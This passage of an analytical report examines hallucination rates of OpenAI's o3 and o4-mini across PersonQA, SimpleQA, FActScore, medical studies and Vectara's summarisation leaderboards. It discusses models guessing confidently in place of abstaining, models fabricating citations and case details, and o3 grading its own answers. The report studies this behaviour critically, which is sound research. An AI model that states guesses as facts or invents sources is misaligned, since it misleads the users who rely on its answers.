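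OpenAI's researchers prove a lower limit on how often a model fresh from pretraining gets arbitrary facts of this kind wrong. The limit depends on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. If 20% of the birthday examples are singletons, the model should give a wrong birthday at least about 20% of the time. The exact limit subtracts two terms that are small when there are many possible wrong answers and many training examples, and a third for miscalibration, the mismatch between the probabilities a model assigns and how often it is right.

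This last term matters because a badly calibrated model can have an error rate below the limit. For example, a model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never give a wrong birthday. The researchers conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for pretrained models that stay well calibrated, and that later training could remove them by teaching models to abstain.

The theory broadly fits PersonQA, since obscure facts about people are likely to appear once or never in a model's training data. It also weakens OpenAI's earlier explanation that o4-mini hallucinated more because it was small. OpenAI's summary of the paper says that limits may be easier for a small model to recognize. In its example, a model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, but a model with some knowledge has to estimate its confidence.

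Reasoning can remove some errors too. The paper's example is counting the letters in a word, which DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, does reliably by spelling the word out. But reasoning cannot recover a birthday that was missing from the training text, and most questions in SimpleQA and PersonQA are more like the birthday than the letter count.

### Two small models on the same questions

OpenAI illustrated its argument with the SimpleQA results of o4-mini and its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini. The two models answered about the same share of questions correctly but differed greatly in how often they declined to answer.

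| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Error rate among attempts | 76% | 54% |

On a leaderboard that counts only right answers, o4-mini is two points ahead of the newer model. It attempted 51 more questions per hundred, and gave 2 more right answers and 49 more wrong ones. Any scoring rule that deducts more than about a twenty-fifth of a point for each wrong answer would put the newer model ahead.

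OpenAI chose this example to support its thesis and present its new model favourably, but Google's test shows the same contrast. GPT-5 Mini attempted 40% of the questions in that test, and o4-mini attempted 97%. o4-mini got about 6 more questions right per hundred and about 50 more wrong. Because their accuracy is nearly equal, these two models illustrate guessing better than o3 and o1, which also differ in knowledge.

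gpt-5-thinking-mini still got more than half of its attempted answers wrong. Half of its caution, so to speak, was missing: a model that answered only when it was at least 50% sure, and judged its chances correctly, would have been right at least half the time.

OpenAI's theory can explain why models guess in general, but not why o3 and o4-mini guessed more than the models before them. Most of the popular tests already rewarded guessing when OpenAI trained o1 and o3-mini, yet both declined to answer a large share of the PersonQA questions, so something else must explain the increase. The paper relies on proofs and a survey of tests, and doesn't include an experiment that trains the same model under different scoring rules.

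### Does reasoning training discourage abstention?

OpenAI's much larger use of reinforcement learning for o3 is an obvious possible cause of the guessing. If training reinforces attempts that reach a correct answer and never rewards "I don't know", more of it should make a model answer more often. OpenAI has not published copies of o3 from before and after this stage, so outsiders have to test this on other models.

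Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The early stages taught the model to imitate good answers and then to favour answers that people preferred. Both mostly improved abstention, although abstention on problems with missing information fell sharply in the first stage. After the last stage, reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check, the model abstained less often on questions it should have declined. This is the closest published parallel to the suspected change between o1 and o3, although the Tülu models are much weaker and their reinforcement stage was small by OpenAI's standards.

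The study also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. One was a version of Llama 3.3 trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and the other was s1.1, a reasoning version of Qwen 2.5. Abstention fell by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training usually covers. The models often invented the missing information and then solved the problem. The 24% drop is the study's best-known result, but it provides little evidence about reinforcement learning itself, because both models learned to reason by imitating worked solutions.

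Longer reasoning did not help either. Kirichenko and colleagues raised the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Its accuracy improved, but its abstention stayed level on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on another. The results for o1, whose reasoning effort users can set, were mixed.

Some reasoning models seem to have the information they need to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the models expressed uncertainty more in their chains of thought than in their final answers, which were often definite anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also finds that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to act on the distinction, and it proposes a method for improving their abstention.

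Reinforcement learning may instead damage calibration, leaving a model unable to distinguish guesses from facts it learned in training. As evidence, OpenAI's paper reprints two charts from the GPT-4 report. They show that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right before reinforcement learning, and matched it less well afterwards. But GPT-4's training relied on human feedback, and the charts cover only multiple-choice questions, so they don't show what happened to o3 on open questions about people.

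There is also good evidence that reinforcement learning for reasoning doesn't always make a model guess. The reasoning models o1 and o3-mini declined far more often than o3 on PersonQA. gpt-5-thinking-mini, which OpenAI also trained by reinforcement learning, declined half of the SimpleQA questions. OpenAI gave the larger gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting this, and its recall on AbstentionBench was higher than o3's. These models differ from o3 in many other ways, so gpt-5-thinking's higher recall can't be traced to that reward alone.

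Models without reasoning training also guess. In Google's test, GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, attempted 99.3% of the questions, the same share as o3. *Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More?* makes a similar point about GPT-4o and concludes that reasoning is probably not the cause. It adds that GPT-4.5 declined less often and also hallucinated less, which looks more like justified confidence. OpenAI took the same position in May 2025, in a statement that IEEE ComSoc's *Sources* (2025) quoted from the New York Times: "Hallucinations are not inherently more prevalent in reasoning models."

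What a company rewards in training seems to matter more than whether the model reasons. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers probably makes models abstain less unless the training also rewards abstaining, and this may well be what happened to o3 and o4-mini. Instructions can partly reverse the effect. When Kirichenko and colleagues put a description of when not to answer before the question, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often, without declining many more questions that they should have answered.

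### How much of the rise was guessing

The wrong-answer rate is the share of questions a model fails to get right multiplied by W/(W+A), the share of those failures on which it answers anyway. For o1 on PersonQA, this is 53% × 30% = 16%. If o3 had answered the same share of its failures as o1, its wrong-answer rate would have been 41% × 30%, or about 12%, lower than o1's. Changing one factor at a time splits the rise over o1 into two parts, in percentage points. The ranges show how much the split depends on which factor changes first.

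| Test | Model | Rise over o1 | From answering more of its failures | From failing on more or fewer questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o3 | +17 | +21 to +27 | −4 to −10 |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | +32 | +24 to +29 | +3 to +8 |
| SimpleQA | o3 | +7 | +9 | −2 |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | +35 | +8 to +13 | +22 to +27 |

By this calculation, guessing alone would have raised o3's hallucination rate by more than it actually rose on both tests, but o3's better knowledge offset part of the increase. On PersonQA, at least three-quarters of o4-mini's excess over o1 came from answering questions that o1 would have declined, while on SimpleQA most of it came from knowing less. OpenAI's remark about small models, which it made about PersonQA, therefore fits SimpleQA better.

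These are upper estimates of guessing, because the calculation treats every wrong answer as one the model could have withheld. Some wrong answers must come from confident false memories, such as a wrong date that appears on many websites. Some of o3's additional right answers were lucky guesses, which the calculation counts as knowledge. The earlier calculation, based on the error rate among attempts, attributed only 7 to 10 of o3's 17 additional points on PersonQA to the additional attempts. That is a low estimate, because it treats the higher error rate as a separate cause even when the rate rose because o3 attempted harder questions.

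Guessing therefore accounts for between two-fifths and all of the rise in o3's hallucination rate on PersonQA. The upper part of that range is more plausible, because o3 got more questions right than o1 on both tests, which would be unlikely if it had lost much of its knowledge. It is harder to say whether o3 could have recognised its bad guesses. One way to find out would be to ask it the same questions with stated confidence thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, and see whether it declined to answer more often as the penalty for wrong answers rose.

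## Long answers, with and without web search

When someone asks about a person, ChatGPT usually writes several paragraphs and chooses which facts to include. OpenAI first published results for o3 and o4-mini on such answers in August 2025, in the GPT-5 system card, which included them as older models for comparison. OpenAI ran the test with and without web search, so the results also show how much search helped.

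### How OpenAI checked the claims

The prompts came from two public collections, LongFact and FActScore. A language model wrote the LongFact questions, which call for detailed answers about broad concepts or specific objects such as people and places. The FActScore prompts are requests for biographies.

OpenAI used o3 to check the answers in two steps. First, o3 listed every factual claim relevant to the prompt, leaving out fiction and counting repeated claims once. In the example OpenAI gave it, a two-sentence answer to "Who is Barack Obama?" contains six claims, including that he is an attorney and that he was president from 2009 to 2017. If the answer had given the wrong years, one claim in six would have been false.

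In the second step, o3 took the claims in batches of ten, searched the web up to three times per claim for evidence, and marked each claim true, false or unsure. When the tested model had no web access, OpenAI told o3 to ignore remarks such as "no reliable information is available", so they didn't count against the model.

The biography test comes from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which splits each biography into short statements and checks them against Wikipedia. A biography's score is the share of its statements that Wikipedia supports. The model's score is the average over the biographies it wrote, excluding any it declined to write. One minus this average is a claim-level error rate.

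OpenAI's version is more lenient in one respect. Min and colleagues counted a statement as unsupported if Wikipedia didn't mention it, such as a claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to various charities. OpenAI instructs o3 to mark a claim false only if evidence contradicts it, so o3 would probably mark a vague invention like this "unsure". OpenAI doesn't explain how it counts the unsure claims. Its rates are therefore not comparable with the 2023 results, in which ChatGPT scored 58.3%.

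It is also unclear whether OpenAI averages answer by answer, as Min and colleagues did, or pools all the claims. Suppose a model makes two claims about an obscure person and 38 about a famous one, and one claim in each answer is false. Pooling gives 2 false claims out of 40, or 5%. Averaging the two answers' rates gives about 26%, because the short answer counts as much as the long one. The title of OpenAI's charts, "Average Hallucination Rate", fits either method, and OpenAI doesn't report how many prompts it used or how many claims each model made.

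Another weakness is that o3 graded its own answers. It might repeat the error that produced a false claim and mark the claim correct, although the required web searches should reduce this risk. If o3 graded its own answers too leniently, its true error rates are higher than the published ones, and its lead over o4-mini in the biographies is smaller than reported. OpenAI reported a human check of the grader it used on ChatGPT conversations, but not of this one.

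### The results

The table shows the percentage of claims that o3 marked false. OpenAI published no result for GPT-4o with search.

| Test | Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | o3 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| LongFact, concepts | o4-mini | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| LongFact, concepts | GPT-4o | 0.9 | – |
| LongFact, objects | o3 | 7.9 | 5.1 |
| LongFact, objects | o4-mini | 9.6 | 4.1 |
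| LongFact, objects | GPT-4o | 1.1 | – |
| FActScore, biographies | o3 | 24.2 | 5.7 |
| FActScore, biographies | o4-mini | 37.7 | 5.1 |
| FActScore, biographies | GPT-4o | 5.6 | – |

The values without search come from an OpenAI chart, and the table assigns them to models by their order in that chart. The match is safe for o3 because its values are five to seven times those of gpt-5-thinking, which is consistent with OpenAI's text. GPT-4o's values are the least certain because they are close to those of gpt-5-main, the fast model in the GPT-5 family (0.8, 1.3 and 6.9), but confusing the two would hardly change the comparison with o3.

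### Biographies from memory

Without search, o4-mini's error rate on biographies is about 1.6 times o3's, nearly the same ratio as on the PersonQA questions they attempted. Both tests require a model to recall facts about people, so their results should agree if PersonQA is a valid measure of how reliably models do this.

The rates are lower than on PersonQA, probably because a model writing a biography can choose its facts. It can mention a politician's party and leave out the name of her school, whereas a short question may ask for that name. Long answers are not inherently easier to get right. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) compares how models answer the same factual questions separately and in one longer query. Almost all the models tested were more accurate on the separate questions, partly because one error in a long answer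 made further errors more likely. The study did not test o3.

Scores also depend heavily on how well known the people are. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people in their sample to 16% for the least known. They chose people across the whole range of fame, so a test of this kind includes many about whom a model has learned little. Broad concepts such as those in LongFact appear much more often in training data, which would explain why o3's error rate there was only a quarter as high.

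Relative to GPT-4o, o3 did much worse on long answers than on short questions. On SimpleQA, o3 gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-4o, and on PersonQA the two were probably almost level. In biographies written from memory, o3's share of false claims was more than four times GPT-4o's, and on both LongFact sets it was about seven times as high. A developer replacing GPT-4o with o3 would not have expected this increase from the short-question results.

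GPT-4o may have made fewer claims or safer ones, and either can lower a claim-level error rate. For example, a short hypothetical biography of a minor composer might make eight claims, such as his nationality and the century he lived in, all of them true. A longer one might make 40 claims, of which 34 are true, including the names of his teachers and the dates of his premieres. The short biography has an error rate of 0% and the long one 15%, although the long one contains more than four times as many true facts. Min and colleagues acknowledged this limitation of their score, which measures precision (how much of what a model wrote is right) but not recall (how much of the relevant information it included).

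Stopping after one paragraph also helps accuracy, because most models do worst later in an answer. In all three systems that Min and colleagues tested, statements near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the beginning. They suggested that biographies start with basics such as nationality, which are also the most common facts in training data, and that later statements may build on earlier mistakes.

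*Beyond Precision* (2026) measures recall as well as precision. On one of its collections of long answers, GPT-4o-mini had the highest precision but limited recall, while Llama-3.1-70B had the best combined score because it covered more of the relevant facts. If GPT-4o, which is in the same family as GPT-4o-mini, behaved similarly in OpenAI's test, part of its lead over o3 comes from leaving out relevant facts. OpenAI has not published the counts of true claims per answer needed to check this.

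Longer answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation, however. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) compares two open reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six tests of long answers. Both reasoning models made more false claims on every test. QwQ-32B also wrote more detailed answers than its counterpart, which may explain its additional false claims. But DeepSeek-R1 gave less detail than DeepSeek-V3 and still hallucinated more. o3 could likewise have been less accurate than GPT-4o even at the same length.

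Yet gpt-5-thinking, also a reasoning model, had a rate of only 3.7% on biographies without search. OpenAI wrote that it had trained the GPT-5 models to hallucinate less when relying on their own knowledge, with a particular focus on open-ended factual prompts. LongFact and FActScore use such prompts, which may be why GPT-5 improved much more on them than on SimpleQA, where gpt-5-thinking was only slightly better than o3.

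Short answers can also be inaccurate. *HalluScore* (2026) tested models on Arabic questions chosen because they tend to provoke hallucinations. It reports that o3's answers averaged 5.2 words and that more than 80% were factually wrong. Claude Opus's answers were almost five times as long, and 33% were factually wrong. More of its answers than o3's were partly false, as one would expect when each answer contains more claims.

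### What web search changed

With search, o3's error rate on biographies fell about fourfold, from 24.2% to 5.7%, and o4-mini's fell more than sevenfold, from 37.7% to 5.1%. Search eliminated o4-mini's 13.5-point disadvantage and left its error rate slightly below o3's. This fits OpenAI's explanation that small models hallucinate more because they know less, since a model that can look up a birthplace doesn't have to remember it.

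The ChatGPT biographies in the 2023 study contained about 35 claims on average. In a biography of that length, o3's error rates imply eight or nine false claims without search and two with it. For o4-mini, search would reduce the number from thirteen to about two.

Search helped much less with general topics. On LongFact's questions about concepts, o3's hallucination rate fell by only 1.4 points, and o4-mini's rose from 2.3% to 3.1%. The 0.8-point increase may be chance, or web pages may have led o4-mini to add specific details it would otherwise have left out. OpenAI wrote in its gpt-oss card that browsing "tends to reduce" hallucinations, and o4-mini's result suggests that it doesn't always do so.

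The measured benefit of web search may also be somewhat too large. Because o3 checks answers using the web, it could confirm a false claim by finding the page that the model copied it from. An error from memory is less likely to have a web page to support it. OpenAI also doesn't report how often each model actually searched when browsing was enabled.

A model can make mistakes even when it has good sources. Min and colleagues also tested PerplexityAI, a system that searched the web, and it scored 71.5%, well below what it could have achieved by copying the right Wikipedia pages. They examined 30 of its unsupported statements and found that a third contradicted a single Wikipedia sentence in a word, name or date. For example, PerplexityAI wrote that the baseball player Eric Hacker had been a league's "Pitcher of the Year", when he had been its pitcher of the week. PerplexityAI is now an old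 system, but o3 and o4-mini could make the same kind of error when they misread a page. With the same web access, gpt-5-thinking got 1.0% of its claims in biographies wrong, so most of o3's remaining errors were avoidable.

The two rates apply to different uses of the model. ChatGPT has search on by default, as OpenAI noted, while many API requests have no search tool. The PersonQA figures and the biography rate without search both greatly overstate the errors the model is likely to make when a ChatGPT user asks about a little-known person. They are a much better guide to the errors o3 is likely to make when a developer sends it the same request without a search tool.

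### Invented references

A model can also invent the sources it cites. Figures for GPT-4o, which was released before o3, give an idea of the scale. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, a study of literature reviews on mental health, reports that GPT-4o fabricated 35 of 176 citations (19.9%). The rate was lowest for the most familiar topic, major depressive disorder, at 6%, compared with 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder.

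*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* covers 2,736 references that the later ChatGPT-5 gave for recommendations in orthopaedics. About 7% were fabricated, but only 49% were correct in every detail. The rest cited real publications with errors in the title, page numbers or another detail. Counting only invented sources therefore misses many references that would misdirect a reader.

o3's release fell between those of the two models, but its citation error rate need not lie between theirs. In the biographies without search, it made far more false claims than either GPT-4o or the GPT-5 models. Nor does web search remove the problem. Earlier studies mostly asked models for references from memory, while *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found invented ones even when models could search.

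### Medical answers and expert reviews

OpenAI's own results show smaller differences between the models in medicine. One part of HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, measures hallucinations in difficult conversations, using examples that at least two physicians validated. OpenAI reported these error rates in the GPT-5 system card.

| Model | Error rate |
|---|---|
| o1 | 11.1% |
| o4-mini | 11.9% |
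| o3 | 12.9% |
| GPT-4o | 15.8% |

This chart includes o1, unlike the LongFact and FActScore charts. o3 had a higher error rate than o1, as on PersonQA, but by less than 2 percentage points, and o4-mini came between them. GPT-4o did worst, although it had done best on biographies. PersonQA was therefore a poor predictor of how the models would compare on difficult medical questions. Despite its lower hallucination rate, o1 did far worse than o3 on another part of HealthBench, which counts failures to inform users properly in potentially urgent situations. Its error rate there was 18.5%, against 3.4% for o3.

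Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, gave four models descriptions of 19 radiotherapy incidents and asked them to work out the causes. Two medical physicists rated the resulting reports without knowing which model had written each one. They found fabricated, irrelevant or inaccurate information in 61% of cases for o3, 32% for GPT-4o, 29% for Grok 3 and 11% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

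The 61% figure corresponds to 23 of 38 ratings, two for each of 19 cases. The difference between o3 and GPT-4o is only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), and it is based on a yes-or-no judgement of each report as a whole. Wang and colleagues described the problems as generally minor, typically explanations that went beyond the incident description, but they didn't measure severity. The physicists also judged fewer of o3's proposed causes to be correct (77%, against 88% for GPT-4o), so o3's worse result isn't due to the yes-or-no scoring alone.

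The methods section of the radiotherapy study doesn't mention web search, but searching would probably have helped little. The models had to explain what went wrong in one particular clinic, and no web page could have added to the description they already had.

o3 did slightly better than GPT-4o in a larger study, in forensic medicine. For *Can large language models serve as consultants for forensic cause of death*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) took 118 real cases from a Chinese government library, removed the experts' conclusions, translated the rest into English and asked four models for a coroner's report on each case. They used the models' public websites with default settings in June 2025, and don't state whether o3 searched the web. Two forensic pathologists checked the reports for six kinds of hallucination. They found factual errors in 21 of o3's reports and 27 of GPT-4o's. They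 also found fabricated details, such as toxicology tests that weren't in the case file, in 9 of o3's reports and 11 of GPT-4o's.

Fu and colleagues give factual error rates of 24.8% for o3 and 31.9% for GPT-4o, but those percentages imply about 85 reports per model instead of 118. With all 118 in the denominator, the rates would be 17.8% and 22.9%. Either way, the difference is six reports, which is small enough to be chance, so the study gives no good reason to think that o3 was more reliable than GPT-4o. It also gives no good reason to think that o3 was much worse, as it was in the radiotherapy reports and in OpenAI's biographies without search.

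## Summaries of a given text: the Vectara leaderboard

The radiotherapy and forensic studies gave each model a case description to work from, but they covered only 19 and 118 cases. Vectara, a company that sells software for searching documents and answering questions from them, has run a larger test with supplied texts since 2023. Its *Hallucination Leaderboard* ranks models by how often their summaries contain something the source doesn't support, so it measures grounded hallucination. The company added o3 and o4-mini within two weeks of their release.

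### How Vectara tests a model

Vectara sends each model about 1,000 short documents, one at a time, and instructs it to write a concise summary of the core information using only that document. Half of the documents are shorter than about 217 words, and a quarter are no longer than 42 words.

Vectara says it took the documents mainly from a collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), most of them at Vectara, give a different breakdown in *FaithBench*, a study of the leaderboard's summaries. They report that about 63% of the documents come from collections of news articles and the other 37% from two collections built for testing fact-checking systems, which draw mostly on Wikipedia. Some passages are easy to misread. One mentions a song called "Hourglass" by the duo Disclosure and then a James Taylor album of the same name, and GPT-4o wrote that the song was on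 the album.

HHEM-2.1, a language model that Vectara trained to detect hallucinations, then compares each summary with its source and gives it a score between 0 and 1. Vectara counts a score below 0.5 as a hallucination. The published figure is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, so a summary flagged for one unsupported detail counts the same as one that is wrong throughout.

For 169 of the documents, at least one model declined to write a summary, usually because a word in the text set off a content filter. Vectara says it calculates every model's rate on the remaining 831, so no model can improve its rate by refusing difficult documents. The rate does not measure the quality of a summary, and Vectara acknowledges that a program that copied out the passage would score perfectly.

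Vectara has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells access to HHEM and to a tool that corrects hallucinations, and its own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, ranked fifth on the leaderboard in August 2025. But it has no obvious stake in how OpenAI's models compare with one another.

### The rates for o3 and o4-mini

The table gives the rates for OpenAI's models in the edition of 12 August 2025. "Effort" is a setting that controls how long a reasoning model works before answering.

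| Model | Hallucination rate | Average summary, in words |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 6.8% | 78 |
| o4-mini, low effort | 6.8% | 82 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 5.1% | 79 |
| o4-mini | 4.6% | 82 |
| o1 | 2.4% | 73 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 78 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 1.4% | 96 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 0.8% | 80 |

o3's rate is nearly three times o1's and more than four times GPT-4o's. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older and weaker model, had a rate of only 1.9%. Longer summaries can't explain o3's result, since GPT-4o's were just as long.

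Chance could account for some of these differences. For a rate p measured on n summaries, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For o3, p = 0.068 and n = 831, which gives a margin of 1.7 percentage points. The margin for the difference between two models is the square root of the sum of their squared margins.

| Comparison | Difference in points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| o3 and o1 | 4.4 | ±2.0 |
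| o4-mini and o1 | 2.2 | ±1.8 |
| o3 and o4-mini | 2.2 | ±2.2 |
| o1 and GPT-4o | 0.9 | ±1.3 |

o3 is clearly worse than o1 by this measure, and o4-mini probably is too. The difference between o3 and o4-mini is borderline, and it disappears if o4-mini runs at low effort.

The total of 831 is doubtful. Flagging 56 of 831 summaries would give a rate of 6.7%, and flagging 57 would give 6.9%, so no whole number of summaries gives o3's 6.8%. GPT-4o's 1.5% is impossible for the same reason. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* quotes a more precise rate of 0.795% for o3-mini, which matches 8 out of 1,006. Vectara probably now uses all the summaries a model writes and never updated its description of the method. With 1,006 summaries, the margin of error on the difference between o3 and o4-mini shrinks to 2.0 points, just below the difference itself.

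A paired comparison would better test whether o3 hallucinates more than o4-mini, because all the models summarised the same documents. It would count only the documents on which one model hallucinated and the other did not. The published rates are consistent with HHEM flagging 68 of o3's 1,006 summaries and 46 of o4-mini's. If no document was flagged for both models, o3 would be worse on 68 and better on 46, and chance would produce a split that uneven about 4% of the time. If 30 documents were flagged for both, the split would be 38 to 16, and chance would produce one that uneven about 0.3% of the time. Vectara has published the summaries, so an outsider could run this comparison with the free version of HHEM.

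### Why the rates differ from the system card's

Vectara's results, like the system card's, show o3 and o4-mini hallucinating more than o1. But o3 has a higher rate than o4-mini on Vectara's leaderboard, while o4-mini had the higher rate on both of OpenAI's question sets. o3's rate on the leaderboard is about a fifth of its PersonQA rate, and o4-mini's is about a tenth.

Lower rates are unsurprising, because a model summarising a short article has all the facts in front of it. Memory and willingness to abstain largely determine a model's PersonQA rate, but they matter much less on Vectara's test, where every model in the table summarised at least 98% of the documents. A model can still add something from memory, draw a conclusion that the passage doesn't support, or join facts that don't belong together, as GPT-4o did with the song and the album.

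Knowing more can even be a disadvantage. In an example from Bao and colleagues, a summary of a passage about President Biden's visit to Japan calls him Joe Biden. The first name isn't in the passage, so the annotation rules class it as a hallucination, though a benign one. A model that didn't know the name couldn't have added it. o3-mini, which got only about a fifth of the PersonQA questions right, has the lowest hallucination rate in the table.

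Vectara nevertheless calls its summarisation rate "a good analogue to determine how truthful the models are overall". It argues that a model that departs from a text it was told to follow is likely to go wrong elsewhere too. It also objects to testing models on known facts, because outsiders can't tell whether a model learned a fact in training or is guessing. This objection is weak against SimpleQA, since a wrong date misleads the user whether the model misremembered it or made it up.

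Results for other companies' models also count against Vectara's claim. In Google's closed-book test of short factual questions, Claude Opus 4 gave far fewer wrong answers than GPT-4o. On Vectara's leaderboard, Claude Opus 4 has a hallucination rate of 4.8%, about three times GPT-4o's. Using either test to choose between these two models for the other task would have led to the wrong choice.

Among OpenAI's own models, the two tests agree more closely. From lowest to highest rate, the PersonQA order is o3-mini, o1, GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini, if GPT-4o's rate there was 30%. Vectara's order is o3-mini, GPT-4o, o1, o4-mini and o3. The only differences are that o1 and GPT-4o swap places, as do o3 and o4-mini, and on Vectara's test the rates within each pair are close enough that chance could explain their order. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, but OpenAI may have trained o3 and o4-mini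 in a way that made unsupported claims more likely on both kinds of task. A greater willingness to guess at forgotten facts can't fully explain the results, because summarizing a given text doesn't require a model to recall facts.

### How reliable is the detector?

Everything so far depends on HHEM judging the summaries correctly. Lech Mazur, who developed the confabulation leaderboard, found that using a model to evaluate summaries led to a very high error rate and different rankings. He was writing about a popular leaderboard on GitHub, evidently Vectara's, but published no figures.

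Bao and colleagues picked passages on which five automatic detectors often disagreed about the summaries. Eleven people, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labelled 660 summaries by ten models. The researchers then scored each detector by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries it flags and the share of faithful ones it passes. Random guessing would score 50%. HHEM-2.1 scored 55.7%, and the best detector, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 57.7%.

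These scores exaggerate the problem because Bao and colleagues deliberately left out the easy cases. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) also tested the free version, HHEM-2.1-Open, on three less selective collections. It scored 51.4% on the difficult summaries and between 64% and 77% on these collections, which is still modest. They write that the leaderboard uses this free version, but Vectara states on its own page that the leaderboard uses the commercial one.

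A detector can make mistakes in both directions. If a share h of summaries contains hallucinations, and the detector flags a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the published rate is

h × s + (1 − h) × f.

o3's 6.8% could mean that 10% of its summaries contain hallucinations and the detector catches 60% of them, with about 0.9% false alarms. It could also mean that only 4% do, with 80% caught and 3.75% false alarms.

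The results for o3-mini make the second case less likely. HHEM flagged only 0.8% of its summaries, so false alarms can't have exceeded that share. Unless o3 writes in a way that sets off many more false alarms, most of its flagged summaries must contain real departures from the source. Missed hallucinations are the bigger worry, and they would make the true rates higher than the published ones. If HHEM misses the same share of hallucinations for every model, their ranking stays the same.

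People also disagree about what to count. Bao and colleagues asked annotators to separate unwanted hallucinations from benign ones, such as adding Biden's first name, and questionable ones, such as "almost 3 hours" for a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes. The annotators agreed well on whether a summary was faithful or had an unwanted hallucination, but much less on the cases in between. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the fourth-lowest rate of the ten models when only unwanted hallucinations counted, and the seventh-lowest when all three kinds did. Vectara's single figure for o3 doesn't show how many of the model's additions a reader would mind.

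Vectara defends automatic grading mainly on practical grounds, saying that it adds new models so often that a large human evaluation would be out of date as soon as it appeared. It also argues that detecting hallucinations is much easier than building a model that never produces them, and that a detector can stand in for people if its judgements correlate highly with theirs. *FaithBench* shows that detectors' judgements often don't correlate highly with people's on difficult summaries. Bao and colleagues still found that the leaderboard's ranking of models generally matched the human one. But when Tamber and colleagues counted every kind of hallucination, the leaderboard reversed the human annotators' order for 16 of the 45 possible pairs of models.

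### A second judge

Tamber and colleagues proposed a replacement called FaithJudge. It uses a general-purpose language model, o3-mini at high effort, to judge a new summary after showing it several summaries of the same article in which people have marked the hallucinations. On the clear cases in *FaithBench*, FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84%, against 53% for HHEM-2.1-Open. Its ranking of the ten models differed from the human ranking on only 6 pairs.

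Vectara's *FaithJudge Hallucinations Benchmark* (2025) applies this judge to 511 responses per model. The models summarized articles, answered questions from supplied passages, and described local businesses from structured data such as opening hours and customer reviews. The July 2025 edition has no row for o1. The table gives the percentage of responses with hallucinations, and its summaries column combines two sets of articles.

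| Model | All tasks | Summaries | Questions | Business descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium effort | 17.8 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| o4-mini, medium effort | 25.8 | 30.2 | 11.5 | 32.7 |
| GPT-4o | 15.9 | 19.8 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.5 | 16.7 | 6.5 | 12.0 |

Here o4-mini did worse than o3 at every effort setting, as it did overall in the system card. The overall difference of 8 points is outside the margin of error of about 5. But 26 of o4-mini's 41 additional failures came from the business descriptions, a task that the older leaderboard doesn't include. On summaries alone, the difference is 5.4 points, which is within the margin of about 8. So neither leaderboard shows convincingly which model summarises more faithfully.

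The FaithJudge results also cast doubt on how much worse o3 is than GPT-4o. On the older leaderboard, o3's rate was more than four times as high as GPT-4o's, but on FaithJudge the overall difference is 2 points, which could easily be chance. The evidence that o3 is worse than o3-mini is stronger, because o3 had the higher rate under both judges.

Vectara built this test from articles on which detectors had disagreed and from source texts on which at least one earlier model had hallucinated, so the higher rates don't mean that o3 fails on one in six ordinary documents. The measured rate also depends on the judge. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge the same 511 responses from o3-mini, each guided by the human annotations. Gemini 2.0 Flash found hallucinations in 29 responses (6%), o3-mini itself in 64 (13%), and Llama 4 Maverick in 94 (18%). The three judges still ranked the tested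 models in nearly the same order.

### The harder edition of November 2025

By late 2025, many models had such low hallucination rates on the old documents that the leaderboard no longer distinguished them well. Vectara announced a new edition in *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*, which replaced the original thousand documents with 7,731 articles. Some are as long as 32,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short book. The articles cover fields such as law, medicine and finance, and about half are what Vectara calls high-complexity texts, including an extract from a technical manual for a computer chip.

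The new prompt forbids inference as well as outside knowledge, and limits a summary to a fifth of the original's length. It also gives the model a sentence to use if it can't summarise the text. Vectara leaves these refusals out of the hallucination rate and reports them separately. Since it no longer compares models only on documents they all summarised, a model can now lower its rate by declining the difficult ones. To limit this effect, Vectara restricts its chart of the best models to those that answered at least 95% of the time.

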